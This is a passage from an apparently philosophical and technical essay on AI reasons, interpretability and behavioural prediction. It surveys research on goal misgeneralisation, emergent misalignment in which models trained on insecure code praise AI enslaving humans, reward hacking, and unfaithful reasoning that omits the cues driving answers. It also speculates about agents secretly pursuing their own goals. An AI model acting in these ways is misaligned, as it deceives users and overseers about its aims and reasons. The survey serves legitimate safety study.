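Hornischer and Leitgeb deal only with epistemic reasons, which are reasons to believe something. Their formula needs a list of numbers and a set of labelled situations, and the numbers can come from any source. If the bank's lobby happened to be warmer on days when future defaulters came in, its thermometer would have a reasons vector that supported "this borrower will default". The strength of a reason therefore measures what an observer could learn from a neuron, whether or not the network takes the neuron's activity to support anything.

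The experiments go beyond the thermometer example by showing that changing the neurons changes the output roughly as one would expect from their strengths. The strengths are therefore useful evidence about states that work like beliefs, just as the edits to the Othello network were. But they don't show what would make refusing a loan a good idea, so even if the method worked perfectly on the network at Lucie's bank, it would find at most the belief half of Davidson's pair.

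### Giving and asking for reasons

Followers of the philosophers Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom say that someone enters the "space of reasons" by taking part in a social practice, so they don't look for reasons inside an agent. A person who asserts something undertakes to defend it if challenged and to accept what follows from it, and other people keep track of whether they do. Leonardo Marchettoni's *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons* (2025) uses Brandom's theory to argue that the extreme complexity of deep networks doesn't prevent AI systems based on them from being rational agents. His test is whether a system can play what Brandom calls the game of giving and asking for reasons. On this view, opacity has little to do with step 3, because people can judge an argument without inspecting the neurons of whoever made it.

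The network that scored Lucie can't play, because it takes in application forms and puts out numbers. The bank could add a language model to answer questions about the scores, but fluent answers wouldn't be enough. Suppose the model says that Lucie's income was too low, and the next day the network passes someone with a lower income and an otherwise identical record. A loan officer who did that would have to explain the difference or withdraw what she had said. In Brandom's game, giving a reason means accepting such consequences, so what matters is whether the system's later decisions answer to its earlier explanations. (With a language model that makes the decisions itself, this is partly a question of whether its stated reasons are reliable.)

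Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, also draw on Brandom but are much less willing to count machines as participants in giving and asking for reasons. They argue that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief or an action only if one or more people accept responsibility for them. A loan officer whose stated reason turns out to be false can lose her colleagues' trust or her job. A system that loses nothing may be able to say all the right things without being a participant. But Marchettoni's criterion is easier to apply, since we can observe whether a system defends and revises what it says, whereas it is hard to say what a machine would have to be capable of losing.

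### People who make up their reasons

Zerilli's main argument against holding machines to a higher standard than people is that people are opaque too. The members of a parole board can't describe what happens in their brains, yet prisoners have to accept the reasons the board gives. If a network takes over the board's job and is no harder to understand than a brain, Zerilli thinks it should meet the same standard unless there is some special reason to treat it differently.

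People's reports of their own reasons can also be false. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four pairs of stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best. The pairs were identical, but the shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. They explained their choices by the quality of the stockings. None mentioned the position without prompting, and almost all denied that it could have influenced them. In several experiments, Nisbett and Wilson also compared people's explanations of their own behaviour with the guesses of outsiders who had only read a description of the situation. The two were often much the same, which suggests that people sometimes explain themselves by working out a plausible reason.

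This is a problem for anyone who rejects machine explanations merely because they are simplified or sometimes wrong. It also weakens the argument that if nobody can get an accurate account of a network's reasons, it has none, since by that standard the shoppers had no reasons either.

But the comparison doesn't show that networks have reasons. The shoppers were wrong about why they chose one pair of stockings over another, but they did want the best pair and believed they had chosen it. A made-up explanation of a network's output may be false in a more basic way, because the network may have no reasons at all. The experiment could equally well lead us to trust people's explanations less instead of trusting machines more, for example by checking a parole board's decisions against its stated reasons.

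*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* identifies another difference. When people give a reason for a decision, they tend to adjust their later behaviour to fit it. A loan officer who has told Lucie that her income was too low will feel some pressure to turn down the next person who earns the same, even if the first decision had more to do with the officer's mood. So even if the explanation was false at first, giving it makes it a better guide to the officer's later decisions. The methods that explain a network's outputs don't regulate the network in this way, so a network that LIME shows to have relied on snow will go on relying on it.

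Engineers could reduce this difference by retraining a network until its outputs agreed with the explanations the bank had given. Hornischer and Leitgeb take a small step towards this by using reason strengths as a training target. The network would then act in line with its published reasons because its developers had trained it to. That might be good enough for Lucie's purposes. It would also give people some of the help with prediction that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think is missing, even if no one ever settles what is going on from the network's own perspective.

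### When reasons are the wrong explanation

People sometimes do things that no reason explains, and searching for one can be a mistake. If Betty runs a red light because her foot is slow on the brake, she has no hidden reason for driving on. Social scientists have long faced the problem of how to understand strange behaviour in another culture, and whether it is ever right to call it irrational. Browning and Theunissen (2026), in *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI*, compare this problem with strange behaviour in language models. They favour the pragmatic approaches that social scientists developed, which allow for more than one kind of explanation. They think these approaches can also help people recognise when a model's behaviour is irrational and better explained in non-rational terms.

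The Sokoban network shows how researchers can test whether an explanation by reasons applies. The mechanical explanation for its failure on very large boards, that its planned routes faded too early, led to a repair that worked. An explanation by reasons could be that the network thought the distant targets weren't worth the trouble. But then making the targets more valuable should have helped, and nobody has found anything in the network that weighs value against effort. The case of the image classifier that mistakes huskies for wolves is less clear-cut. From the claim that it believes snow indicates a wolf, we can predict that it will label a husky in the snow as a wolf and may miss a wolf on grass. The language of reasons is at least useful here, even if a plain rule would do as well.

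Suppose Lucie's score rises by 60 points when a clerk retypes her application in capital letters. Someone could say that the network believes careful people write in capitals. If so, other signs of care, such as a form with no blanks or spelling mistakes, ought to raise the score too. If they don't, the bank should look at how its software turns letters into numbers.

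## Predicting behaviour in new situations

In step 5 of their argument, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini claim that people find it hard to predict what they cannot explain, especially in new situations. A trained network can surprise people there for two reasons. Several rules may fit its training data, so the data don't determine which one it will follow elsewhere. Or it may already have learned one of those rules, but people can't see which because the network is opaque. Better tools for looking inside networks would help with opacity, but developers couldn't use them to find out before training which rule a network will learn.

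### When the data fit two goals

Langosco and colleagues, whose mouse ran to an empty corner instead of the cheese, also tested other pairs of goals. They trained a network to find a yellow diagonal line, then put it in mazes containing a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those in which it had to cross the line to reach the gem.

In another game, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys earned nothing and fetching them took time.

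Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, explain that which goal a network learns in such cases depends on its built-in tendencies and on chance, such as the random numbers it starts from. They call a failure goal misgeneralisation only if the system could still do the intended task and its behaviour fits some other goal. An agent that just gets stuck when its input image is turned upside down does not meet this definition, and its failure is less worrying.

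The problem also arises without rewards. Shah and colleagues gave a language model with 280 billion parameters ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each example had exactly two unknowns and began with a request for their values. When the researchers asked for 6 + 2, the model asked what 6 was. The examples fitted the rules "ask for what you don't know" and "always ask something first" equally well.

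More varied training can help. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on a game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and the agents learned to run right and ignore the coin. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, but this fix requires developers to think of moving the coin. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied training methods that automatically look for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward. An agent that runs past coins does badly on the rare level where the coin has moved, so the method trains it on more levels like that. They prove that goal misgeneralisation can't occur if training makes the agent's largest shortfall as small as possible, although current methods don't always achieve this.

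Some ambiguities are harder to remove. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers a system that is trained to answer questions using labels that are always correct. The system may learn to give the correct answer, or the answer the human engineer would give. The two answers differ only on questions the engineer would get wrong, and the engineer can't supply correct labels for those questions.

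### Which yellow?

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe the choice of the gem as a bias for colour over shape. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler version of the maze and found a less natural explanation. The network receives each picture as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is red and green together, so an agent can find a yellow line using only the red grid or only the green one. An agent that uses only the red grid can detect a yellow gem but not a green line.

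Given a choice between a green line and a yellow gem, many agents preferred the line and others the gem. Their training differed only in the random numbers that set their starting weights and their mazes. Anyone who had concluded from the original test that such agents like yellow things would have been wrong about many of them. The choice of grid doesn't fully explain the agents' preferences either. In a version with plain black backgrounds, an agent's preference between green and red lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how it chose between a yellow gem and a red line.

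In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict which of two objects an agent would choose from its training history. They trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, then trained most of them again on a different object. They tested each agent on all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects. The choices were fairly consistent. For about 90% of the remaining pairs, object scores based on some of an agent's choices correctly predicted which object it would choose more often. Agents trained on a second object kept some of their attraction to features of the first.

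Brown and Young's predictive model gives each agent ten hidden numbers, one for each colour or shape, and simulates how training changes them. In the simplest case, training raises the value of the goal object to some level $V$, and other objects gain value according to the features they share with it. If feature $f$ has salience $s_f$, an agent trained on object $g$ gives object $x$ the value

$$v(x) = V \times \frac{\sum_{f \text{ shared by } x \text{ and } g} s_f^2}{\sum_{f \text{ of } g} s_f^2}$$

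Suppose the goal was a red cross, shape has salience 2, colour has salience 1, and $V$ is 5. A blue cross is then worth 4 and a red ring is worth 1. If the agent goes to one of them, it chooses the cross with probability $1/(1+e^{-(4-1)})$, or about 95%. The full model also allows training on one feature to change the value of another. It has 57 adjustable numbers, shared by all 298 agents. When Brown and Young fitted these numbers using only agents with one stage of training, the model still predicted the choices of agents with two stages better than the alternatives they tried.

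Shape influenced these agents more than colour did, the opposite of what the yellow gem seemed to show. The bias that settles an ambiguous case can therefore change with the network and the pictures, so a bias found in one experiment can't be assumed to hold in another. Brown and Young also trained each agent only once, so they can't say how much a different random start would have changed its choices.

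Even so, their result poses a difficulty for step 5. Brown and Young predict what an agent will do in a new maze from how much it values each object, much as one might predict a person's choices from their desires. The agents had learned only to raise a reward, and nobody had looked inside them for anything like a desire. Smolin and Wilder made similar predictions from the beliefs they inferred from language models' answers.

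### Brackets

To study opacity separately, researchers need networks that have learned different rules from the same kind of data. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers, the type of network used in language models, to accept or reject strings of brackets. Two rules fitted the training data. The counting rule accepts a string if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones at any point, reading from the left. Every training string passed both rules or failed both. All the networks correctly classified at least 99% of new strings of this kind.

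The unfamiliar test strings all pass the counting rule and fail the nesting rule. For example, "())(" passes the counting rule because it has two brackets of each kind, but it fails the nesting rule because its first three symbols include two closing brackets and only one opening bracket. The string ")(" also has equal numbers of each kind, but it fails the nesting rule at the first symbol because it starts with a closing bracket.

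Eighteen networks, all with a single layer, followed neither rule on the unfamiliar strings. They accepted strings that began with an opening bracket and rejected all others.

| Rule | "())(" | ")(" |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | Accept | Accept |
| Nesting | Reject | Reject |
| First symbol | Accept | Reject |

An observer who tested only ")(" could mistake one of these networks for one that had learned nesting. The networks can't have been using the first-symbol rule on familiar strings, because the rule gets about half of the unacceptable ones wrong. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early in training, and that the networks later learned to suppress it on familiar strings but not on others. Testing any number of familiar strings would therefore not have revealed the rule.

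Li and colleagues then tried to tell which rule a network had learned by examining its internal calculations on familiar strings. Transformers contain attention heads, which determine how much each earlier symbol contributes to the calculation at a given position. At the end of the string, where the network classifies the string, some heads reliably distinguished the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones up to that point. In "())(" the only such position is the third. This information is useful for the nesting rule but not for the counting rule, so they guessed that networks with such a head would follow the nesting rule.

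They were mostly right. Of the two- and three-layer networks with such a head, 96% rejected most of the unfamiliar strings, as the nesting rule requires. But about a third of the networks that rejected most of these strings had no such head, so the method missed them.

People could often make better predictions without looking inside the networks. Li and colleagues also made predictions from each network's size and from its weight decay, a training setting that discourages large weights. They scored each method by how often it would rank a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen network of another kind, so guessing would score 0.5.

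| Basis of the prediction | Similar networks already seen | New combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Size and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Attention heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |

Training settings were a better guide than attention heads for someone who had seen how similar networks turned out. When the combination of settings was new to them, the settings were almost useless, but the attention heads still helped. This supports a limited version of step 5, that opacity does most harm when there is no record of similar cases. However, the heads didn't show any reasons, only that the network was keeping track of something that one of the rules requires.

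The attention patterns didn't provide a correct causal explanation either. Li and colleagues forced all the heads in each network to spread their attention evenly, to test whether the networks would stop following the nesting rule. Some networks did follow it less. But when one common type of head had kept its pattern on the unfamiliar strings, removing the pattern made networks follow the rule more closely, so the pattern had been making them less likely to follow it. In a second experiment, 79 networks learned to turn English statements into questions. Again, an attention pattern helped to predict which grammatical rule a network would use on unfamiliar sentences, but removing the pattern made almost no difference.

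The heads that worked against nesting reliably predicted what a network would do, but were misleading about why. Sandbags outside houses are similar: they are a good sign that a street floods, although they keep water out. A buyer can use them to decide where not to live, but a council that removed them, thinking they caused the flooding, would make it worse. The gap between explaining and predicting that appeared in the match in Seoul can therefore also appear inside a network, where researchers might expect a good predictor to be part of the mechanism.

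Li and colleagues compared hundreds of tiny networks that had a few known candidate rules. Nobody trains 270 copies of a leading language model to compare them, and its developers rarely have a complete list of the rules it might have learned.

### Forecasting from samples

The simplest way to predict a system without understanding it is to try it many times. If it misbehaves with probability $p$ on each input, the probability of seeing no misbehaviour in $n$ tests is $(1-p)^n$. This is still about 5% when

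$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A failure rate of three in a thousand is still barely compatible with 1,000 tests without a failure. At that rate, a million uses would produce 3,000 failures. The calculation also assumes that people will use the system on the same kinds of input as in the tests, but new situations involve different kinds of input. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that developers cannot fully predict how a model will behave.

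Rare outcomes of training also make behaviour hard to predict. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to find a white line, changing only the random numbers. Exactly one highly competent agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If one in 512 is the true rate, someone who trained 100 agents would have an 82% chance of seeing none like it.

Even a very good record can be misleading, as with the Go program KataGo, which is far stronger than any human player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat KataGo. The new program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could easily beat the new program. In its best-known strategy, it sacrifices nothing at first but lets KataGo surround a small group of its own stones, then surrounds KataGo's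 ring of stones from outside. KataGo doesn't respond to the threat until it is too late to save the ring. A strong amateur learned the strategy and used it to beat top programs without a computer's help.

Ordinary games would hardly ever have revealed this weakness, because sensible opponents don't play that way. Predicting from reasons would also have failed. A spectator who assumed that KataGo wanted to win and that it believed a surrounded group is in danger would have confidently expected it to save the ring. This is a serious problem for the idea that beliefs and desires are the best guide when there is no relevant past behaviour to go on, since they are a good guide only if the system is also rational in the new situation. Wang and colleagues found the weakness by having a program search for it, after which a human player could predict KataGo's mistake and exploit it.

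### Emergent misalignment

A small amount of extra training can also change a language model's behaviour far outside the subject of that training. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained models to answer coding requests with insecure code, without warning the user. Some of the models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and said that AI should enslave humans. Training on similar code did not have this effect when the requests said the code was for a computer security class.

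The data again fitted several rules, such as "write insecure code", "harm the user" and "act as a malicious person would". *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Betley and colleagues discovered the effect by accident. When they surveyed other researchers before publishing, most found the result very surprising.

It is hard to say how often misalignment occurs, and any forecast of its rate depends partly on how it will be measured. In *Position* (2026), Gupta, Nutter and colleagues scored the same set of answers with different judges and cut-offs, and the share that counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also trained a model on harmless statements of unpopular tastes, and 5.9% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) finds that models with similar overall rates can misbehave in very different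 ways. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost at once, but that this was largely due to a difference in the length of the responses.

With these reservations, researchers can now predict some of what surprised them in 2025. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe advice on one subject and measured how often they gave unsafe advice on others. If $p_{\text{in}}$ is the rate on the trained subject and $p_{\text{out}}$ the rate on another, they found that approximately

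$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) = \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Suppose $\alpha$ is −0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.5 for medical advice and do-it-yourself advice. A model that gives unsafe medical advice half the time will then give unsafe do-it-yourself advice about 31% of the time. If the medical figure is 84%, the do-it-yourself figure will be about 50%.

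For each pair of subjects, roughly the same line fitted models of different sizes from different developers. When Mukherjee and colleagues left one model out and predicted its behaviour from the others, the line typically explained 67% of the variation in unsafe advice, and 94% in a similar test with flattery. In one of the exceptions, they trained models on advice about extreme sports and tested them on medical advice, and the slope $\beta$ was 0.16 for one model and between 0.39 and 0.66 for the others. A forecaster also has to train the new model and measure its behaviour on one subject before predicting the rest.

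Li, Dai and colleagues made their predictions from each model before any harmful training. They recorded its internal activity on the training examples and on 822 test questions, and measured how far each question was from the average training example. After training, the models tended to give more harmful answers to the closer questions. The average correlation was −0.73, where −1 would mean that closer questions always got more harmful answers. But they averaged the harmfulness scores of up to 20 questions at a time and reported the best-performing layer of each network, so individual answers are probably harder to predict. Adding a few random pieces of text to the end of a question could also greatly change how harmful the answer was, and distance didn't predict those changes.

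*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sets the harder task of predicting, before training, whether a particular dataset will make a particular model noticeably more prone to a particular kind of misbehaviour. It includes more than 5,000 such questions, covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of misbehaviour. Leading language models asked directly for forecasts scored between 0.48 and 0.65 on the scale where guessing gets 0.5.

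A simple statistical model did much better, scoring 0.80 on models and datasets it had not been fitted to. It combines four numbers. Two are how often that kind of misbehaviour increased in earlier training runs and how often the original model already chose the bad answer. A language model reads the dataset and provides the other two, which rate how strongly the data push towards that misbehaviour and towards misbehaviour in general. Chen and colleagues measured misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions, so it is unclear how well their forecasts apply to open conversation.

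### The villain explanation

A popular explanation of emergent misalignment is that the model has adopted a "persona", or character. Language models learn from human writing to imitate many kinds of people, and on this view, training on malicious code makes them act like a malicious person. This explains the model's behaviour in everyday psychological terms, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think can't be done for ordinary networks. If the explanation is good, it should help people predict what a model will do, not only describe what it has done.

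Some of the evidence for it comes from inside the models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies a feature of a model's activity that represents a "toxic persona". Strengthening the feature makes misalignment worse and weakening it reduces misalignment. In some cases, the feature signalled that a training procedure would cause misalignment before any appeared in the model's sampled answers. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, strengthened single features in well-behaved models and got misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. When they searched a million web documents for the origins of such features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

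*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a set of persona directions in a model before any harmful training, and these directions predicted how the model would shift over the next 375 training steps. Removing them from the model's activity during training reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions changed nothing. This is a better test of prediction than finding a villain feature in a model that is already misaligned, which may only describe the change. However, the result comes from one model, in which misalignment was generally weak.

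Li, Dai and colleagues reject the idea of a general evil persona. They compared models that had received harmful training with models that they had only told to act evil. The link between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.75 in the trained models and −0.08 in the instructed models. However, the models differed widely, and in one of the four the link was just as strong with instruction as with training.

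Another of their results is harder to dismiss. They took a model trained on bad medical advice and removed from its activity the "misalignment direction" found in a copy trained on insecure code. Its rate of misaligned answers rose from 4.5% to 15.3%. The rate should have fallen if both copies had learned the same villainous character. If harmful training does produce a character, different data seem to produce different ones.

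One would also expect a character to be reasonably consistent. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained copies of one model on six kinds of harmful data. Some of the models acted harmfully and described themselves as misaligned, while others acted just as harmfully but identified as aligned AI systems. Calling the second group villains who lie about themselves doesn't help predict how a model will describe itself, because if a villain may either confess or lie, the explanation fits both answers.

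Chen and colleagues' statistical model gives the persona idea more support. It relies almost entirely on the rating of how strongly a dataset encourages misbehaviour in general. The researchers included this rating because, if training changes a model's character, data that encourage one vice should make others more common too. The rating had a correlation of 0.79 with the number of kinds of misbehaviour that increased after training. Misbehaviour might spread for other reasons, such as the similarity between questions that Li, Dai and colleagues measured, but the rating researchers chose because of the persona idea does predict how new models will respond to new data.

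The researchers who were surprised in 2025 would probably have expected a programmer who secretly put security holes into customers' software to be dishonest in other ways, but they didn't expect a language model to generalise like that. Explaining behaviour by character was little use for prediction until an experiment showed that the explanation might apply to language models.

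## Agents that reason in language, and whether their stated reasons can be relied on

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose building AI systems that keep their beliefs, goals and plans as written sentences, so that people don't have to guess what a network has learned. They call such a system a language agent. It consists of one or more text files and an ordinary program that repeatedly calls a language model and updates the files between calls. In 2023 they estimated that the rise of language agents should reduce the risk of a catastrophe from uncontrolled AI about tenfold, partly because anyone could read what an agent was planning.

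### A day in Smallville

Their main example is *Generative Agents* (Park, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023), in which 25 agents played the inhabitants of a simulated town called Smallville. All the agents used the same language model, gpt-3.5-turbo. Each began with a paragraph about a character's job, relationships and aims, which the program split into separate memories. The memories of one character, John Lin, include that he keeps a pharmacy and loves his family.

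An agent's main file is its memory stream, a dated list of sentences. Many of them record observations, such as "The refrigerator is empty". The list soon becomes too long to fit in a prompt, so before a decision the program selects the memories with the highest scores:

$$\text{score} = \text{recency} + \text{importance} + \text{relevance}$$

The program rescales recency, importance and relevance so that each runs from 0 to 1. Before rescaling, recency falls by 0.5% for every hour of game time since the program last retrieved the memory, so it is down to 43% after an unused week. The model rates the importance of each new memory from 1 to 10, and it gave 2 to cleaning a room and 8 to asking a crush out on a date. To measure relevance, the program converts the memory and the current situation into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning, then measures how similar the lists are.

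The agents also draw general conclusions, which Park and colleagues call reflections. When the importance ratings of recent events total more than 150, the program gives the model the 100 latest memories and prompts it for questions they could answer. It then retrieves memories relevant to those questions and prompts the model for conclusions, with the numbers of the memories that support them. One conclusion was that Klaus Mueller is dedicated to his research, "because of 1, 2, 8, 15". Reflections changed the agents' choices. When a user asked Klaus whom he would like to spend an hour with, the version without reflections chose Wolfgang, a neighbour he often passed, while the version with them chose Maria, who shares his interest in research.

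Without a plan, the model sent Klaus to lunch at 12, 12:30 and 1. The program therefore prompts the model to plan the day in five to eight parts, then to divide these into hours and finally into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. It stores the plan in the memory stream too. The program also gives the model new observations and prompts it to decide whether the character should continue with the plan or react. If the output is to react, the program has the model rewrite the rest of the plan. For example, if a user changes the state of Isabella Rodriguez's stove to "burning", she turns it off and makes her breakfast again.

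Park and colleagues made one agent, Isabella, who works at the café, intend to hold a Valentine's Day party from 5 to 7 p.m., and gave another agent, Maria, a crush on Klaus. Isabella invited friends and customers and spent the previous afternoon decorating. Maria helped her and invited Klaus. Five agents turned up at 5 p.m. Someone who had read Isabella's file beforehand could have predicted much of what she did without knowing anything about the model's weights.

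### Sentences that work as beliefs

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) suggest that an agent believes what the plain statements in its memory stream state, and desires what its sentences beginning "You desire that" describe. Storing a sentence in a file doesn't make it a belief, since a diary contains sentences too, but they argue that the agent's program gives the sentences their roles by specifying how the model processes them in deciding what to do. They think interpretationists should agree, because Isabella's many conversations have little in common except the party.

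A language agent also comes closer than most networks to having the separate beliefs that Ramsey and colleagues looked for. A programmer can delete "The keys are in the refrigerator" from the agent's file without changing any other sentence, much as Henry forgot only that fact during his nap.

Critics objected that a program could store the opposite of each task and reverse it before use, so its file would contain "Do not write a poem" when the agent was about to write one. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini replied that stored sentences need not keep their ordinary meanings. They claim that someone who knows a particular agent's design can work out how to translate its sentences into its beliefs and plans, which in this case only requires adding or removing a "not".

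This is a good reply about the program, which people wrote and can read. But a stored sentence affects the agent's behaviour only through the language model, and the program can't guarantee that the model will use the sentence as intended. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked for an alternative history in which Woodrow Wilson was "the world's first fascist dictator". The model, Qwen3-8B, wrote about the real, peace-seeking Wilson in 29 of 30 responses. When the researchers replaced Wilson's name with a fictional one, it described a peace-seeker in only 3 of 30. What the model had learned about Wilson in training outweighed the sentence in its prompt. If an agent's file contained a similar sentence, a reader of the file might confidently predict the wrong behaviour.

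Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that the underlying model is opaque, but they say an agent's plans are still readable. They compare the model to the neurons of a person, whose plans we can understand even though we can't follow the neural activity that produces them.

The comparison works better for plans than for reasons. Suppose Alice were a language agent whose file contained her wishes to send e-mail and to see her assistant. The program's records would show whether both wishes were in the prompt when the model planned her trip to the office. If they were, the records couldn't show which one led the model to plan the trip, because that depends on what happened inside the model. The memory numbers attached to Klaus's reflection look like the reason log that Chalmers wants, but the model wrote those numbers too, so they are only as reliable as its other explanations.

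### How the assumptions of 2023 have fared

A very capable model might have goals of its own and write plans for Isabella's party that secretly served them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini thought this unlikely because of how language agents worked in 2023. Nobody told the model that its outputs were driving an agent, so it had no incentive to give misleading answers and no way of knowing which answers would help it. Its weights also stayed fixed while the agent ran, so to follow a secret long-term plan it would have had to leave notes in the agent's memory, where people could read them.

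This was a fair description of Smallville, where a typical request was to rate the importance of buying groceries, but it doesn't fit many later agents well. *SENTINEL* (2026) describes agentic reinforcement learning, in which developers train the language model itself as a policy that acts in an environment over many steps. They have used it for software engineering, web search, online shopping, and controlling websites and devices. The survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers have increasingly turned to reinforcement learning because a model must learn when to act and how to recover from failures, in addition to using tools correctly.

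*Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) sets out one version of this training. The model receives a question $q$, then writes a thought and an action, such as a call to an external tool. The result of the action joins the text the model has to work with, and the cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to increase

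$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\,[R(y)]$$

where $y$ is a complete run and $R(y)$ is a reward that depends on whether the final answer is correct. Many methods have the model attempt each task several times and learn from the differences in reward. Suppose one attempt in four succeeds and earns 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25, so in a simple version the successful attempt counts as 0.75 better than average and each failure as 0.25 worse. Training makes the steps of the successful attempt more likely and those of the failures less likely. If all four attempts succeed or all four fail, the model learns nothing from the task.

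A model trained in this way works from a record of its own actions and their results, so it has plenty of evidence that its outputs affect something, even if nobody tells it. Its weights may stay the same once customers start using the agent, but training on similar tasks has already shaped them. A bad habit from training could recur without a secret note in the agent's memory, because the weights would produce it at every call.

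Reinforcement learning also brings the loss function back, in the form of a reward. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had hoped that language agents would avoid the familiar problem of systems earning a reward without doing the intended task. They cite a system that was supposed to learn to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red brick's underside, so it learned to flip the brick over. They point out that a language agent could instead be told to put the red bricks on top of the blue ones.

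But if developers then train the agent with a badly chosen reward, it may learn to do whatever scores well, despite the instruction in its file. A language model that already understands the instruction is less likely to go wrong than a system that starts from random weights, but the instruction no longer determines what the agent will aim at. The reward in the formula also depends only on the final answer, so the model gets no extra reward for a thought that correctly describes why it acted.

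### Robots and shorthand

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expected language agents to struggle with tasks that require know-how or experimentation. Researchers now test general language models on such tasks, including controlling robots. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, Artificial Analysis (2026) had models control a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised every task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then attempted the tasks in scenes with different rooms, lighting and task details. People can read notes and code, so in this respect the system is more like a language agent than like Gato.

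How easily an observer can understand a model's instructions to a robot depends on how the model controls it. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested language models with several kinds of control over robots, from direct motor commands to more abstract instructions. The purpose of a movement is clear from the instruction "pick up the cup", but an instruction to turn one joint by three degrees could be part of almost any task.

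The notes may also depart from ordinary English. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that when the model played unfamiliar games whose rules it had to discover, it wrote the rules down in logical form and developed its own shorthand to track the game and plan its actions. On 96% of levels it needed fewer actions than the median human tester.

This weakens the defence that anyone who knows a language agent's design can translate its files. A programmer can find the rule for reversed tasks in the agent's code, but a shorthand invented by the model isn't defined there, so readers would have to work out its meaning from how the model uses it. That may be easy for a compact list of game rules, but the agent's design doesn't guarantee it.

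### Reasons left out

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also considered whether a model's written reasoning can be trusted. They cite a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, who added remarks such as "I think the answer is (B)" to questions. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sometimes produced arguments for the suggested answer without mentioning the remark. This reasoning was unfaithful, meaning it didn't reflect what had determined the answer. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini were not very worried, because the models in language agents wouldn't receive biased prompts and because GPT-4 didn't make the same mistakes when they tried similar prompts.

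As predicted, better models are harder to mislead. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, note that models now fall for planted cues less often, which makes such cues less useful for testing faithfulness. But when a cue works, models still often fail to mention it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that reasoning models, which reinforcement learning has trained to write out their reasoning before they answer, mentioned the cues they had relied on less than 20% of the time. Other work, however, found them more faithful than models without this training.

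Karvonen and colleagues took cases in which a cue had changed a model's answer and asked the model why it had given that answer. On multiple-choice questions, Qwen3.5-397B attributed its answer to the cue 38% of the time and the much smaller Qwen3-8B 9% of the time. When the cue was the user's own opinion about who had behaved badly in a personal dispute, the figures were 0% and 1%.

A prompt can also bias a model unintentionally. In another of Karvonen and colleagues' examples, a user asked for a short story about two shows from a list of 14. Qwen3-8B chose *Phineas and Ferb*, which was listed first, in all 30 responses, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. When the researchers moved the show to the end of the list, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. The shoppers who praised the stockings on the far right made much the same mistake. Every list has an order, including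 the list of memories an agent's program puts in a prompt, so language agents can't avoid this kind of bias altogether.

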